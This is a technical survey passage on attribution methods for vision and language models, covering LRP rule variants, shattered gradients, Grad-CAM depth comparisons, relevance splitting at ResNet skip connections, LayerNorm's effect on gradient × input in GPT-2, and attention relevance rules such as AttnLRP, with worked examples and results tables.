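Several proposed repairs add negative relevance only near the output. One common combination uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers. With this combination on VGG-16, randomising the later layers changed how strongly the map highlighted each region, but not the details within a region. On ResNet-50, the combination didn't prevent convergence across the whole image. The network's last feature maps are only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 filters cover most of them.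 Another repair, contrastive LRP, subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. This makes the small remaining difference visible but doesn't change the convergence.

### A reply based on alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a different explanation for why these maps ignore the later weights. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, they show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad (a related method with a threshold) and the z+ rule all drop terms from the gradient, which makes the backward signal more similar to the layer's activations.

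Two theorems describe the effect. The first extends Nie and colleagues' result for guided backpropagation to all of these rules. With one hidden layer of many units and random weights that favour no direction, the map is approximately the input itself. The second theorem applies when the weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long. In that case, a backward signal already aligned with the hidden activations produces a map at least as well aligned with the input as a random signal does. Alignment can therefore build up from layer to layer, even with random weights.

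Their measurements on VGG-16 support this. As they applied the modified rules to more layers, starting from the output, the map became more similar to the input. This increase was larger with random weights than with trained ones, whose weight vectors are further from being at right angles to each other. The explanation also covers guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which the theorem on non-negative matrices does not.

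Zheng and colleagues also use an experiment to argue against the rank-one explanation. They set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They argue that a converged map should have survived any change to those layers. But Sixt and colleagues don't predict that for convolutional networks. Their theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros, and they found that the later layers of VGG-16 could still change how much relevance each region receives. Removing nearly all connections can leave most regions with no relevance.

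The original objection was that a map for "cat" should differ from a map for "dog". Zheng and colleagues answer that the maps show the information a network uses, not a score for each input. This explains why the maps stay the same, but it also means the objection is correct. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, a network that distinguishes them must use different evidence for the two scores, and an unchanged map can't show which evidence belongs to which score. Their first theorem adds to the problem because it applies even to a network that has learned nothing, whose map reproduces the whole input.

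They do provide evidence that the maps contain useful information. When they fed guided backpropagation maps back into a ResNet-18 as images, the network was more often right about a photograph if the photograph and its map produced similar evidence in the last layer. However, an attribution method is supposed to attribute the score of one particular class, and a map can pass this test without doing that.

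### Why raw gradients become noisy

Gradient × input keeps the signs that the z+ rule discards, and its maps do change with the class. But in deep networks the maps often look like scattered dots. This is likely because gradients at different inputs become less correlated as a network gets deeper, which Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*.

They first computed the derivative of an untrained network at 256 evenly spaced points. The network had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives resembled white noise.

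The explanation starts from the fact that the derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths whose units are active. Assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that two inputs have a quarter of the units in common. Half of the units active for one input are then also active for the other, so each layer halves the fraction of paths they share. The correlation between the two gradients after L layers is

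1 / 2ᴸ

which is about 0.001 after ten layers. Skip connections let some paths bypass a layer, which slows the decay to (3/4)ᴸ, or about 0.06 after ten layers. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. If a 100-layer network also scales down each block's contribution to a tenth, the predicted correlation is 0.7. Tests on small photographs, with convolutional networks of up to 50 layers, showed the same difference between networks with and without skip connections.

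The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training proceeds. The effect could plausibly cause noisy maps in trained networks, but the analysis doesn't measure whether it does. A noisy map can also be accurate, because a noisy gradient can still correctly describe how the network behaves on inputs close to the image.

### Comparing methods at the same depth

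Grad-CAM maps look much cleaner than gradient maps, but the comparison is usually unfair because engineers normally apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. There it explains only the few layers that follow, while gradient × input explains the whole network. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated the effect of the method from the effect of depth by splitting a network in two, treating the first part as fixed preprocessing and applying every method to the second part. They split it at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer.

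Their test images were 2 × 2 grids of photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the explained class, so 1 is perfect and spreading attribution evenly gives 0.25. The three settings differ in which photographs can influence the output:

- **GridPG** runs the whole grid through the network, so all four photographs can influence the score. If two of them show dogs of different breeds, attribution to the "wrong" dog may be correct.
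- **DiFull** sends each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classifier. The other three can't affect the score, so any attribution to them is certainly an error.
- **DiPart** runs the convolutional layers on the whole grid but gives each classifier only the outputs above one photograph. The others can affect the score only where a filter's field of view crosses the border.

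On GridPG, gradient × input and integrated gradients did poorly at the input of VGG11 and ResNet-18, where their positive attributions fell outside the correct photograph almost as often as inside. Both improved at later layers, and at the final layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also did poorly at the input and middle layers. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from explaining fewer layers.

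The methods ranked differently on DiFull. The gradient methods scored almost perfectly at every depth, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Grad-CAM did worse than on GridPG, even at the final layer. Rao and colleagues had put the same class in two opposite corners. Only one of those photographs could influence the score, but Grad-CAM highlighted both because its averaged weights can't distinguish the two positions. Results on DiPart were similar.

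DiFull can prove that an attribution is wrong if it falls outside the correct photograph, but it can't check attributions inside that photograph. A method could therefore pass by highlighting any part of it.

Rao and colleagues also tried blurring the attributions at the input, which adds up neighbouring contributions so that the noise partly cancels. On VGG11, blurring greatly improved both gradient × input and integrated gradients. With a blur kernel 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel image, integrated gradients at the input did better than Grad-CAM at the final layer, while explaining the entire network. The rank correlation between these two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, which means they began to succeed and fail on the same images. On ResNet-18, blurring helped integrated gradients. It didn't help gradient × input there, probably because of the network's batch normalisation.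 But such a wide blur removes the fine detail that is the main reason to explain a network at the pixel level.

The extended study covered seven convolutional networks, including VGG19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, and found the same trends with depth on all of them. It also added LRP, which scored highly on GridPG at every depth, including the input, when it used the ε rule in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in most convolutional layers.

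This success seems to conflict with the finding that the z+ rule loses information about the class. Rao and colleagues suggest that the scores are high because the ε rule gives the final convolutional layer attributions with mostly correct signs, and the z+ rule preserves those signs all the way to the input. The score at the input therefore largely repeats the score at the final layer. This explanation fits Sixt and colleagues' result for the same kind of combination on VGG-16, where the later layers still controlled how strongly each region was highlighted. A grid test measures only which quarter of the image receives attribution, so it can't detect whether the details within that quarter are the same for every class.

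The high scores also depend on the rule settings. The low values of γ that localised poorly on VGG19 and ResNet-152 did worst at the input, where the signal has passed through the most layers. LRP isn't implementation invariant, so it may not score as well on another network that computes the same function.

### Dividing relevance at a skip connection

A ResNet block computes y = x + F(x), where x arrives through a skip connection and F is a short stack of convolutions called the residual branch. At the addition, LRP has to divide the relevance of y between the skip connection and the residual branch, a problem that doesn't arise in a plain chain of layers.

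The backward pass copies the gradient to both branches instead of dividing it, because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1. Copying relevance in the same way would double the total at every block. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the input would receive 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times the original score. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the standard step at the start of the block, which adds the relevance arriving from the two branches. This step conserves the total only if the division at the end of the block did too.

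Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compared two ways of dividing it. Symmetric splitting gives each branch half. Ratio-based splitting uses the absolute sizes of the branches' outputs, h_s for the skip branch and h_m for the residual branch:

R_s = R · |h_s| / (|h_s| + |h_m|)

R_m = R · |h_m| / (|h_s| + |h_m|)

They also tried sending all relevance through the residual branch wherever the skip branch only copies its input. For a unit with relevance 10, where the skip branch supplied 3 and the residual branch supplied −1, the options give the following results.

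| Rule at the addition | Skip branch | Residual branch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | 15 | −5 |
| Symmetric | 5 | 5 |
| Ratio-based | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Everything to the residual branch | 0 | 10 |

All four conserve the total. Only the basic rule shows that the residual branch lowered the unit's value, but its results become very large when the branches nearly cancel. Ratio-based splitting avoids this by ignoring signs. Bach and colleagues used the same division by absolute size to show that conservation alone isn't enough.

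Otsuki and colleagues tested the rules on ImageNet with ResNet-50. They inserted pixels in order of attribution, then deleted them in the same order, and scored each rule by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Splitting attribution at every skip scored 0.517 with the symmetric rule and 0.545 with the ratio-based rule. Sending all attribution through the residual branch at copying skips, and splitting it only at the remaining skips, scored 0.510 with either rule.

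Otsuki and colleagues also round the finished attribution map to eight levels, which had a much larger effect. In a version without relevance in the copying skips, rounding raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. Since Grad-CAM scored 0.371, most of the lead over it may come from the rounding, which is unrelated to skip connections. They also confirmed on 100 images that the relevance sums to the predicted probability at three depths, but this follows from the formulas and would also hold for symmetric splitting.

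*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) introduces Relative LRP, a rule designed to avoid dividing by sums that can be close to zero. It multiplies each unit's relevance by the weight and the input activation, then divides by the number of inputs instead of the sum of their contributions. Nyiri and Gibaru accept that the total relevance is then conserved only up to a factor.

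The two branches of a ResNet block can acquire different factors, and adding them directly produced visible artefacts in the maps. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each branch so that its total at the start of the block equals its total at the end. The rescaling divides by a sum of positive and negative contributions, which can again be close to zero. They acknowledge that their rule's main advantage does not hold for skip connections.

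In networks without skip connections, Relative LRP also exaggerates the larger contribution more with every layer. Suppose a network computes 3x₁ + x₂ by adding two hidden units, 3x₁ and x₂. If both inputs are 1, they contribute 3 and 1. The published formula gives attributions in the ratio 9 to 1, because it multiplies by the activations at each layer without dividing them out. Adding a layer that only copies the hidden units raises the ratio to 27 to 1, although the function is the same. This happens even on a linear model, where the standard methods agree.

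Symmetric and ratio-based splitting avoid this flaw but don't solve the z+ rule's problem. Both give each branch a non-negative share, so if the residual branch uses the z+ rule, as in Otsuki and colleagues' method, the matrix for a whole block still has no negative entries. The skip branch can slow the convergence by passing some relevance straight through, but the cone still can't widen. The insertion and deletion tests use only the map for each image's correct class, so a map that was the same for every class could still score well.

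## Layer normalisation: gradient × input and GPT-2 without LayerNorm

In a convolutional network without biases, gradient × input attributions sum to the output, though the map may be noisy. In a transformer, they can fail to do so because a single layer normalisation can remove almost all of the sum. Most large language models apply layer normalisation many times between input and output.

### Why the division cannot be merged

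Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its input x and divides by √(v + ε), where v is the variance of x and ε is a small constant. It then multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift h. Every step except the division is as easy to handle as batch normalisation. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, and g and h are the same for every input, so we can merge these three steps into neighbouring linear layers.

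The remaining step is division by a number that depends on the input, unlike the stored divisor in batch normalisation. For example, the layer divides (3, 1) by 1 and (30, 10) by 10, and no fixed matrix can do both. RMSNorm, a variant used in the Llama models, doesn't subtract the mean but has the same kind of division.

### How gradient × input loses the total

For any differentiable function, the sum of the gradient × input attributions equals the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow by the same factor c:

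Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = d f(c·x)/dc, at c = 1

Layer normalisation removes almost all of the effect of such a factor. Leave out g and h, and write x̃ for x minus its mean. Multiplying x by c multiplies x̃ by c and the variance by c², so

yⱼ(c) = c·x̃ⱼ / √(c²v + ε)

If ε were zero, c would cancel and the output would not change at all. With a small ε, the derivative at c = 1 is

x̃ⱼ/√(v + ε) − v·x̃ⱼ/(v + ε)^(3/2) = yⱼ · ε/(ε + v)

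Multiplying by ∂f/∂yⱼ and adding up over j gives the relation between the relevance before and after the layer:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = ε/(ε + v) · Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

Ali and colleagues derive the same equation from their LRP form of gradient × input and call the effect a relevance collapse.

For x = (3, 1) and ε = 0.00001, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the layer outputs almost exactly (1, −1). If the score is the first output, 1, gradient × input attributes 0.000015 to the first input and −0.000005 to the second. These add up to 0.00001, only 1/100,001 of the score. Yet the first input clearly matters, since replacing the 3 with 0 would change the score from 1 to −1.

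In a transformer, the layer normalises each token's vector separately. A token's attribution is the sum over all the numbers in its vector, so the collapse affects the values shown in a heatmap. The fraction of relevance that survives also differs between tokens. If two tokens both have a relevance of 5 after the layer, and their variances are 1 and 0.1, they keep 0.00005 and 0.0005, a tenfold difference.

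Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested gradient × input on sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They counted how often one of the two highest-rated tokens belonged to the verb's subject. On GPT-2 Small, gradient × input succeeded in 26.2% of cases, slightly less than random scores (27.7%), while the size of the gradient alone succeeded in 59.2%. Multiplying by the input therefore lost information about the subject that the gradient contained, as expected from the derivation. Attention also breaks conservation, though, so normalisation may not be the only cause.

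Integrated gradients avoids the collapse in theory, but a zero baseline makes the integral hard to compute because nearly all the change in the layer's output happens at the start of the path. As the vector (3, 1) is scaled up from zero, the output reaches 95% of its final value when the vector is at 1% of its full size, so fifty equal steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, recover only about 3% of the score.

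### What a skip connection changes

In GPT-2, most normalisation layers sit at the start of a branch, and a skip connection leads around them:

z = x + F(LN(x))

Here F is an attention layer or a fully connected layer. Suppose z has a relevance of 10, of which 6 belongs to x and 4 to the branch. The 6 returns through the skip connection unchanged. If F conserves relevance and the variance is 1, the 4 shrinks to 0.00004 at the normalisation, so x receives 6.00004. About 60% of the relevance is kept, but the lost 40% is the share for everything that the branch computed from x.

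BERT instead normalises after the addition, as LN(x + F(x)). The skip connection therefore feeds into the normalisation, so all the relevance has to pass through the division.

GPT-2 also has one normalisation that no skip connection bypasses, just before the final matrix that turns the last vector into a score (logit) for every possible next token. The total relevance falls almost to zero there. Each earlier block then subtracts the relevance of its own branch from the total, so the sum at the input can have either sign and has no fixed relation to the logit. In a small transformer for handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that these sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

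### Holding the denominator constant

Ali and colleagues repair the layer by holding its denominator constant. The forward computation stays the same, but the backward pass treats √(v + ε) as a fixed number. The core of the layer is then a linear function without an additive constant:

y = αCx, with α = 1/√(v + ε)

where C is the matrix that subtracts the mean. For such a function, Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ equals yⱼ exactly, so the total relevance passes through. In the example, the first input now receives 3 × ½ = 1.5 and the second receives 1 × (−½) = −0.5, which sum to the score of 1.

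Applying the basic LRP rule to the matrix αC gives the same result, because α cancels between the numerator and denominator. Implementing this requires only detaching the square root and running ordinary gradient × input. The learned shift h can still absorb some relevance, as biases do in other layers, so the attributions sum to approximately the output.

Ali and colleagues tested this rule alone on nine datasets. In one test, they started from an empty input, restored the words or graph nodes with the highest attributions first, and averaged the probability of the correct class across these steps. In the other, they removed the words or nodes with the smallest attributions first and measured the squared change in the output.

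| Dataset | Restoring (higher is better): gradient × input | Restoring: constant denominator | Removing (lower is better): gradient × input | Removing: constant denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 0.920 | 0.935 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 0.847 | 0.907 | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| BACE, molecules | 0.646 | 0.702 | 2.06 | 1.65 |
| MNIST, digits | 0.942 | 0.947 | 18.06 | 17.55 |
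| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.735 | 2.09 | 1.55 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.829 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.710 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| Meld-S, conversation | 0.591 | 0.632 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| Semaine, conversation | 0.529 | 0.593 | 1.43 | 1.13 |

The rule helped on every dataset in both tests. On the molecules, plain gradient × input did worse than random attributions in the removal test (2.06 against 1.95), but with the rule it did better than random. In the restoring test, the rule alone achieved 79% to 98% of the improvement that Ali and colleagues got by combining it with their rule for attention.

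The improvement shows that layer normalisation distorts attributions relative to each other, as well as shrinking them. These tests depend only on how a method ranks the inputs, so if the layer had shrunk all attributions by the same factor, correcting for it would not have changed the results.

The benefit mostly holds in newer models, with one exception. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* combines the rule with two other changes to the backward pass and tests the method with and without the rule on five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and six datasets. One measure is how far the model's score falls after removing the highest-rated words. On yes-or-no questions, leaving out the rule lowered this measure from 0.69 to 0.36 for the smallest Llama model. But for Qwen-2.5 3B, leaving it out raised the measure on five of the six datasets and made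 no difference on the other. On a second measure, which keeps only the highest-rated words, the rule still helped on five of the six. The paper does not explain why this model differs.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

The constant-denominator rule treats the layer as if it were linear. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made it linear by retraining the network, which shows how attribution methods behave when the division is actually removed. Their experiment extends Heimersheim's work on GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* to all four sizes of the model, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

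They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation layer with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Doing this in every layer at once damages the model beyond repair, so they removed the normalisations one at a time while continuing to train the model on web text. In GPT-2 Small, they first removed the normalisations before the fully connected layers, one every two training steps from step 20. They then removed those for the queries and keys of the attention layers, followed by those for the values. They removed the final normalisation at step 104 and continued training to step 300. An additional loss term penalised differences between the standard deviations of vectors at different positions, because the normalisation layers no longer equalised them.

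Further training changes a model even if its layers stay the same, so Baroni and colleagues also trained control copies that kept LayerNorm. These copies were trained for the same number of steps and with the same learning rates, but without the additional loss term. The table gives the average loss on held-out web text, where lower is better.

| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
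| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The models without LayerNorm did better than the originals, but only because of their extra training on this kind of text. Their loss was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than that of the controls, and longer training did not close the gap. A gap of 0.03 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 3% lower on average. On a broader collection of text, filtered to exclude tokens missing from the training data, the originals did best, and the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher.

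Without the filter, three of 10,000 sequences raised the largest model's average loss to 130. They contained characters, such as tabs, that the retraining data lacked, and the model assigned these characters extremely low probabilities. The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, states more cautiously that the layer is not essential for comparable performance in these models.

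### Direct logit attribution and the effect of removing a component

Because of the skip connections, the vector r that enters GPT-2's final normalisation is a sum of the outputs of all earlier components: r = Σᵢ cᵢ. Direct logit attribution uses this sum to divide a logit among attention heads, fully connected layers and the embedding. It holds the standard deviation σ(r) at its value from the forward pass, which makes the path from r to the logit linear. Each component then receives

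DLA(c) = w · (c − mean(c)) / σ(r)

where w is the row of the final matrix for the chosen token, with the learned scale merged into it. Apart from a constant, these attributions add up to the logit. The method is still in use: *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) applies it with the scale fixed in this way.

To check the attribution, one can subtract c from r, rerun the final normalisation and the last matrix, and measure how far the logit falls. Baroni and colleagues call this the direct effect, because the outputs of all other components stay fixed. They compared the attribution with the direct effect for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The table gives the average difference as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect.

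| GPT-2 Small | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Control | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The last row is zero because the two formulas are algebraically identical once the final layer is linear, so the 49% is the informative result. Direct logit attribution uses the same step as the repair by Ali and colleagues, and its attributions add up as they should. But they differ from the effect of removing the component by about half of that effect.

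The two-number example shows this disagreement. Holding the denominator constant attributed 1.5 to the first input, but replacing that input with zero lowers the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The drop is larger because zeroing the input also halves the standard deviation, from 1 to 0.5, which doubles the result of the division.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula. If S is the standard deviation before a change to a component and S′ the one after it, the logit changes by

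Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDLA

The first term applies to the whole logit, so even a small change in scale can matter. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it lowers the standard deviation by 2%, so that S/S′ is about 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and losing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's attribution.

The scale usually decreases on the tokens where a head contributes most, because the head's output there tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the vector. For one head in the language model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the scale decreased on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Subtracting a component is equivalent to replacing it with zeros, so the 49% may partly reflect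 this choice. A less drastic replacement, such as the output on another text, would probably give a smaller gap.

Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They had to cap extreme values to get this figure and consider it rough. Later heads also compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) switched off important heads in GPT-2 Small while holding all the normalisation denominators at their original values, and the known backup heads kept 81% of their increase. Most of the backup heads' compensation would therefore occur without any rescaling.

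An attribution method can get the size of an effect wrong and still rank components correctly. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied neurons that help the model complete a range of years. Multiplying these neurons' outputs by the final matrix gave essentially the same pattern as patching their direct paths, and only the magnitudes differed. Baroni and colleagues report the average size of the error, which does not show how often direct logit attribution would rank heads in the wrong order.

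But for some components, the attribution misses almost all of the effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons whose output hardly affects any logit directly but increases the length of the final vector. Suppose such a neuron raises the vector's standard deviation from 1 to 1.25, and two words have logits of 10 and 8. Without the neuron, the logits would be 12.5 and 10, so the model would be more confident in its first choice. Direct logit attribution gives the neuron zero for both words. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the loss changed in the original model but not in the one without LayerNorm.

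Whether to hold the denominator constant therefore depends on the question, so conservation can't settle the choice. Dividing up the logit that the model produced requires a fixed scale, since otherwise the parts don't add up. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* defends the rule on similar grounds, arguing that when one component shrinks, normalisation amplifies all the others and hides the first one's importance. But to predict what will happen after removing a head, an engineer has to include the rescaling, because the model will apply it.

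### Attribution patching does not improve

Layer normalisation should also harm attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what happens when one activation replaces another. If the new activation differs from the old one mainly in length, the gradient through the layer is close to zero. Removing the layer should therefore make the estimate more accurate.

Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people receives an object. They patched the vectors entering each block, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate, and compared the estimates with real activation patching. For each layer, they subtracted the total error in the model without LayerNorm from the error in the control, so a positive number would mean improvement. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing LayerNorm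 made no clear difference.

They conclude that the errors probably come from the network's other nonlinearities. The evidence covers one task and the smallest GPT-2 model, and the remaining layers had also adapted to the removal of layer normalisation during training. Still, the evidence is a strong reason to doubt that layer normalisation is the main obstacle.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes several backward rules together and does much better. It replaces the gradients in attribution patching with LRP coefficients, using the constant-denominator rule for normalisation and other rules for attention and activation functions. For the outputs of fully connected layers in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the normalisation rule, and the result from the models without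 LayerNorm suggests that much of the gain comes from the other rules.

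## Softmax attention: relevance rules and attribution patching

Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 left some errors in attribution patching, and attention is a likely source of them. Its softmax can have a gradient close to zero even where a larger change to its input would matter. Like layer normalisation, attention also breaks the conservation of gradient × input.

### How gradient × input breaks conservation

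An attention head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying token j's query by token i's key gives the score qᵢⱼ, from which the softmax computes the weight pᵢⱼ in the head's output:

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ·xᵢ, with pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qₖⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i. The matrix that turns it into a value is an ordinary linear layer, so we can leave it out.

As with layer normalisation, the gradient × input attributions sum to the rate at which the output changes when all inputs grow by the same factor c. The vectors xᵢ grow by c, but the scores grow by c², because each score is a product of two vectors. If the weights stayed the same, yⱼ would also grow by c and the total would be conserved. But larger scores shift weight towards the tokens that already score highest. Taking the derivative at c = 1 gives

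Σ R(inputs) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

Covⱼ is the covariance between the scores and the vectors, with each token i weighted by pᵢⱼ. Ali and colleagues derived this equation. They expect the covariance to be non-zero in practice, because the head computes the scores from the same vectors it averages.

Suppose a head has one query, x′ = 1, and two tokens with x = (2, 0). Each score is the token times the query, so the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 1.76. Gradient × input attributes 2.18 to the first token and 0.42 to the query, for a total of 2.60. If the query is −1 instead, the weights swap and the output is 0.24, but the attributions sum to −0.60, which has the wrong sign. In a network with many heads, gradient × input can therefore give some heads too much of the total and others too little.

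### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout as a way to trace information from the input to the higher layers. The method uses only the attention weights, not gradients.

 It works as follows:

- Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, giving Ā.
- Mix in the identity matrix to represent the skip connection: Â = ½Ā + ½I.
- Multiply the matrices Â of all layers together.

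Each row of rollout's matrix product belongs to one position in the last layer and divides that position's attention among the input tokens. To get one score per input token, the user must choose a row. BERT and the standard vision transformer have a class token, an extra position that can attend to the whole input and whose final state is used for classification, so its row is the natural choice. The Swin transformer has no class token and averages the final positions instead, so no single row corresponds to the prediction. It also computes attention within small windows and merges patches between stages, so its attention matrices have different sizes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to a standard vision transformer but not to Swin-Tiny.

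Language models that generate text have no class token either. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to them by appending the answer to the prompt and using the rows for the answer's positions. The maps had large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because each token can attend only to earlier ones. On questions about a text passage, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. That method suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect.

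Even with a class token, rollout leaves out the values and the fully connected layers. A token with a weight of 0.9 gets most of the credit even if its value is zero. The map is also the same for every class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the hidden activations change.

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) measured how much rollout depends on the architecture. They replaced tokens with a baseline value, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and calculated the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. Higher scores are better. On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, rollout scored 1.31 and random attributions scored 0.01. On the language model LLaMa 2 7B, predicting words in Wikipedia, rollout scored −3.49, much worse than the −0.07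 for random attributions.

### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the weights pᵢⱼ as fixed numbers in the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and the basic LRP rule applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

This rule is implemented like the normalisation rule, except that the attention weights are detached instead of the denominator, so no relevance reaches the queries or keys. In self-attention, a token can still receive relevance through its value. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, so the query sequence receives no relevance from the head.

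On its own, this rule helped much less than the constant-denominator rule for layer normalisation. In the test by Ali and colleagues that restores the most important inputs first, it scored higher than gradient × input on six of nine datasets, the same on one and slightly lower on two. Adding it to the normalisation rule raised the score on all nine datasets, but only by 0.001 to 0.015.

### AttnLRP

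Achtibat and colleagues object that the constant-attention rule can't explain anything that happens in the queries and keys. Their method, AttnLRP, sends relevance through the weights as well:

1. The output is a sum of terms pᵢ·xᵢ. The basic LRP rule divides the relevance among these terms in proportion to their size.
2. Each term is a product, so the weight and the value each receive half of its relevance. With a baseline of zero, this is the Shapley value of a product of two factors.
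3. Relevance passes from the weights to the scores by the rule R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ)).
4. Each score is a product of a query and a key, which again receive half each.

The softmax rule in step 3 comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores. Arras and colleagues prove that it equals gradient × input on that layer. The rule does not pass on all the relevance, which Achtibat and colleagues justify by noting that softmax outputs 1/N for each of N scores even when all the scores are zero. They treat this constant part as a bias, which can absorb relevance as biases do in other layers.

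The methods give the following attributions in the example with x = (2, 0) and a query of 1. The second token always receives zero because its vector is zero.

| Method | First token, as value | First token, as key | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2.60 |
| Constant attention | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

The output is 1.76, so AttnLRP's softmax absorbs 0.67, or 38% of the relevance.

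Rules that force the softmax to conserve relevance can fail badly. An attention score can be zero while its softmax weight is positive, and if the rule assigns relevance to that score, the next step divides by zero or by a tiny stabilising term. Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on a question about Mount Everest, and the relevances reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵. With AttnLRP and with constant attention, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

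AttnLRP is almost as simple to program as the constant-attention rule. Arras and colleagues write each product as half of itself plus a detached copy of the other half. This halves the gradient without changing the output, so gradient × input gives the AttnLRP relevances. The softmax needs no change. Their implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

### Which rule does better depends on the model

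Achtibat and colleagues compared the two rules using their perturbation measure and a question-answering test, which counted how often the highest-rated token was part of the answer to a question about a text passage. Arras and colleagues used their verb test, which checks whether the two highest-rated tokens include the verb's subject. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Model and test | Constant attention | AttnLRP |
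|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, perturbation | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2 7B, film reviews, perturbation | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2 7B, Wikipedia, perturbation | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, answer token | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, answer token | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BERT base, verb's subject | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT large, verb's subject | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 Small, verb's subject | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL, verb's subject | 0.823 | 0.779 |
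| Llama 3.2 1B, verb's subject | 0.690 | 0.884 |
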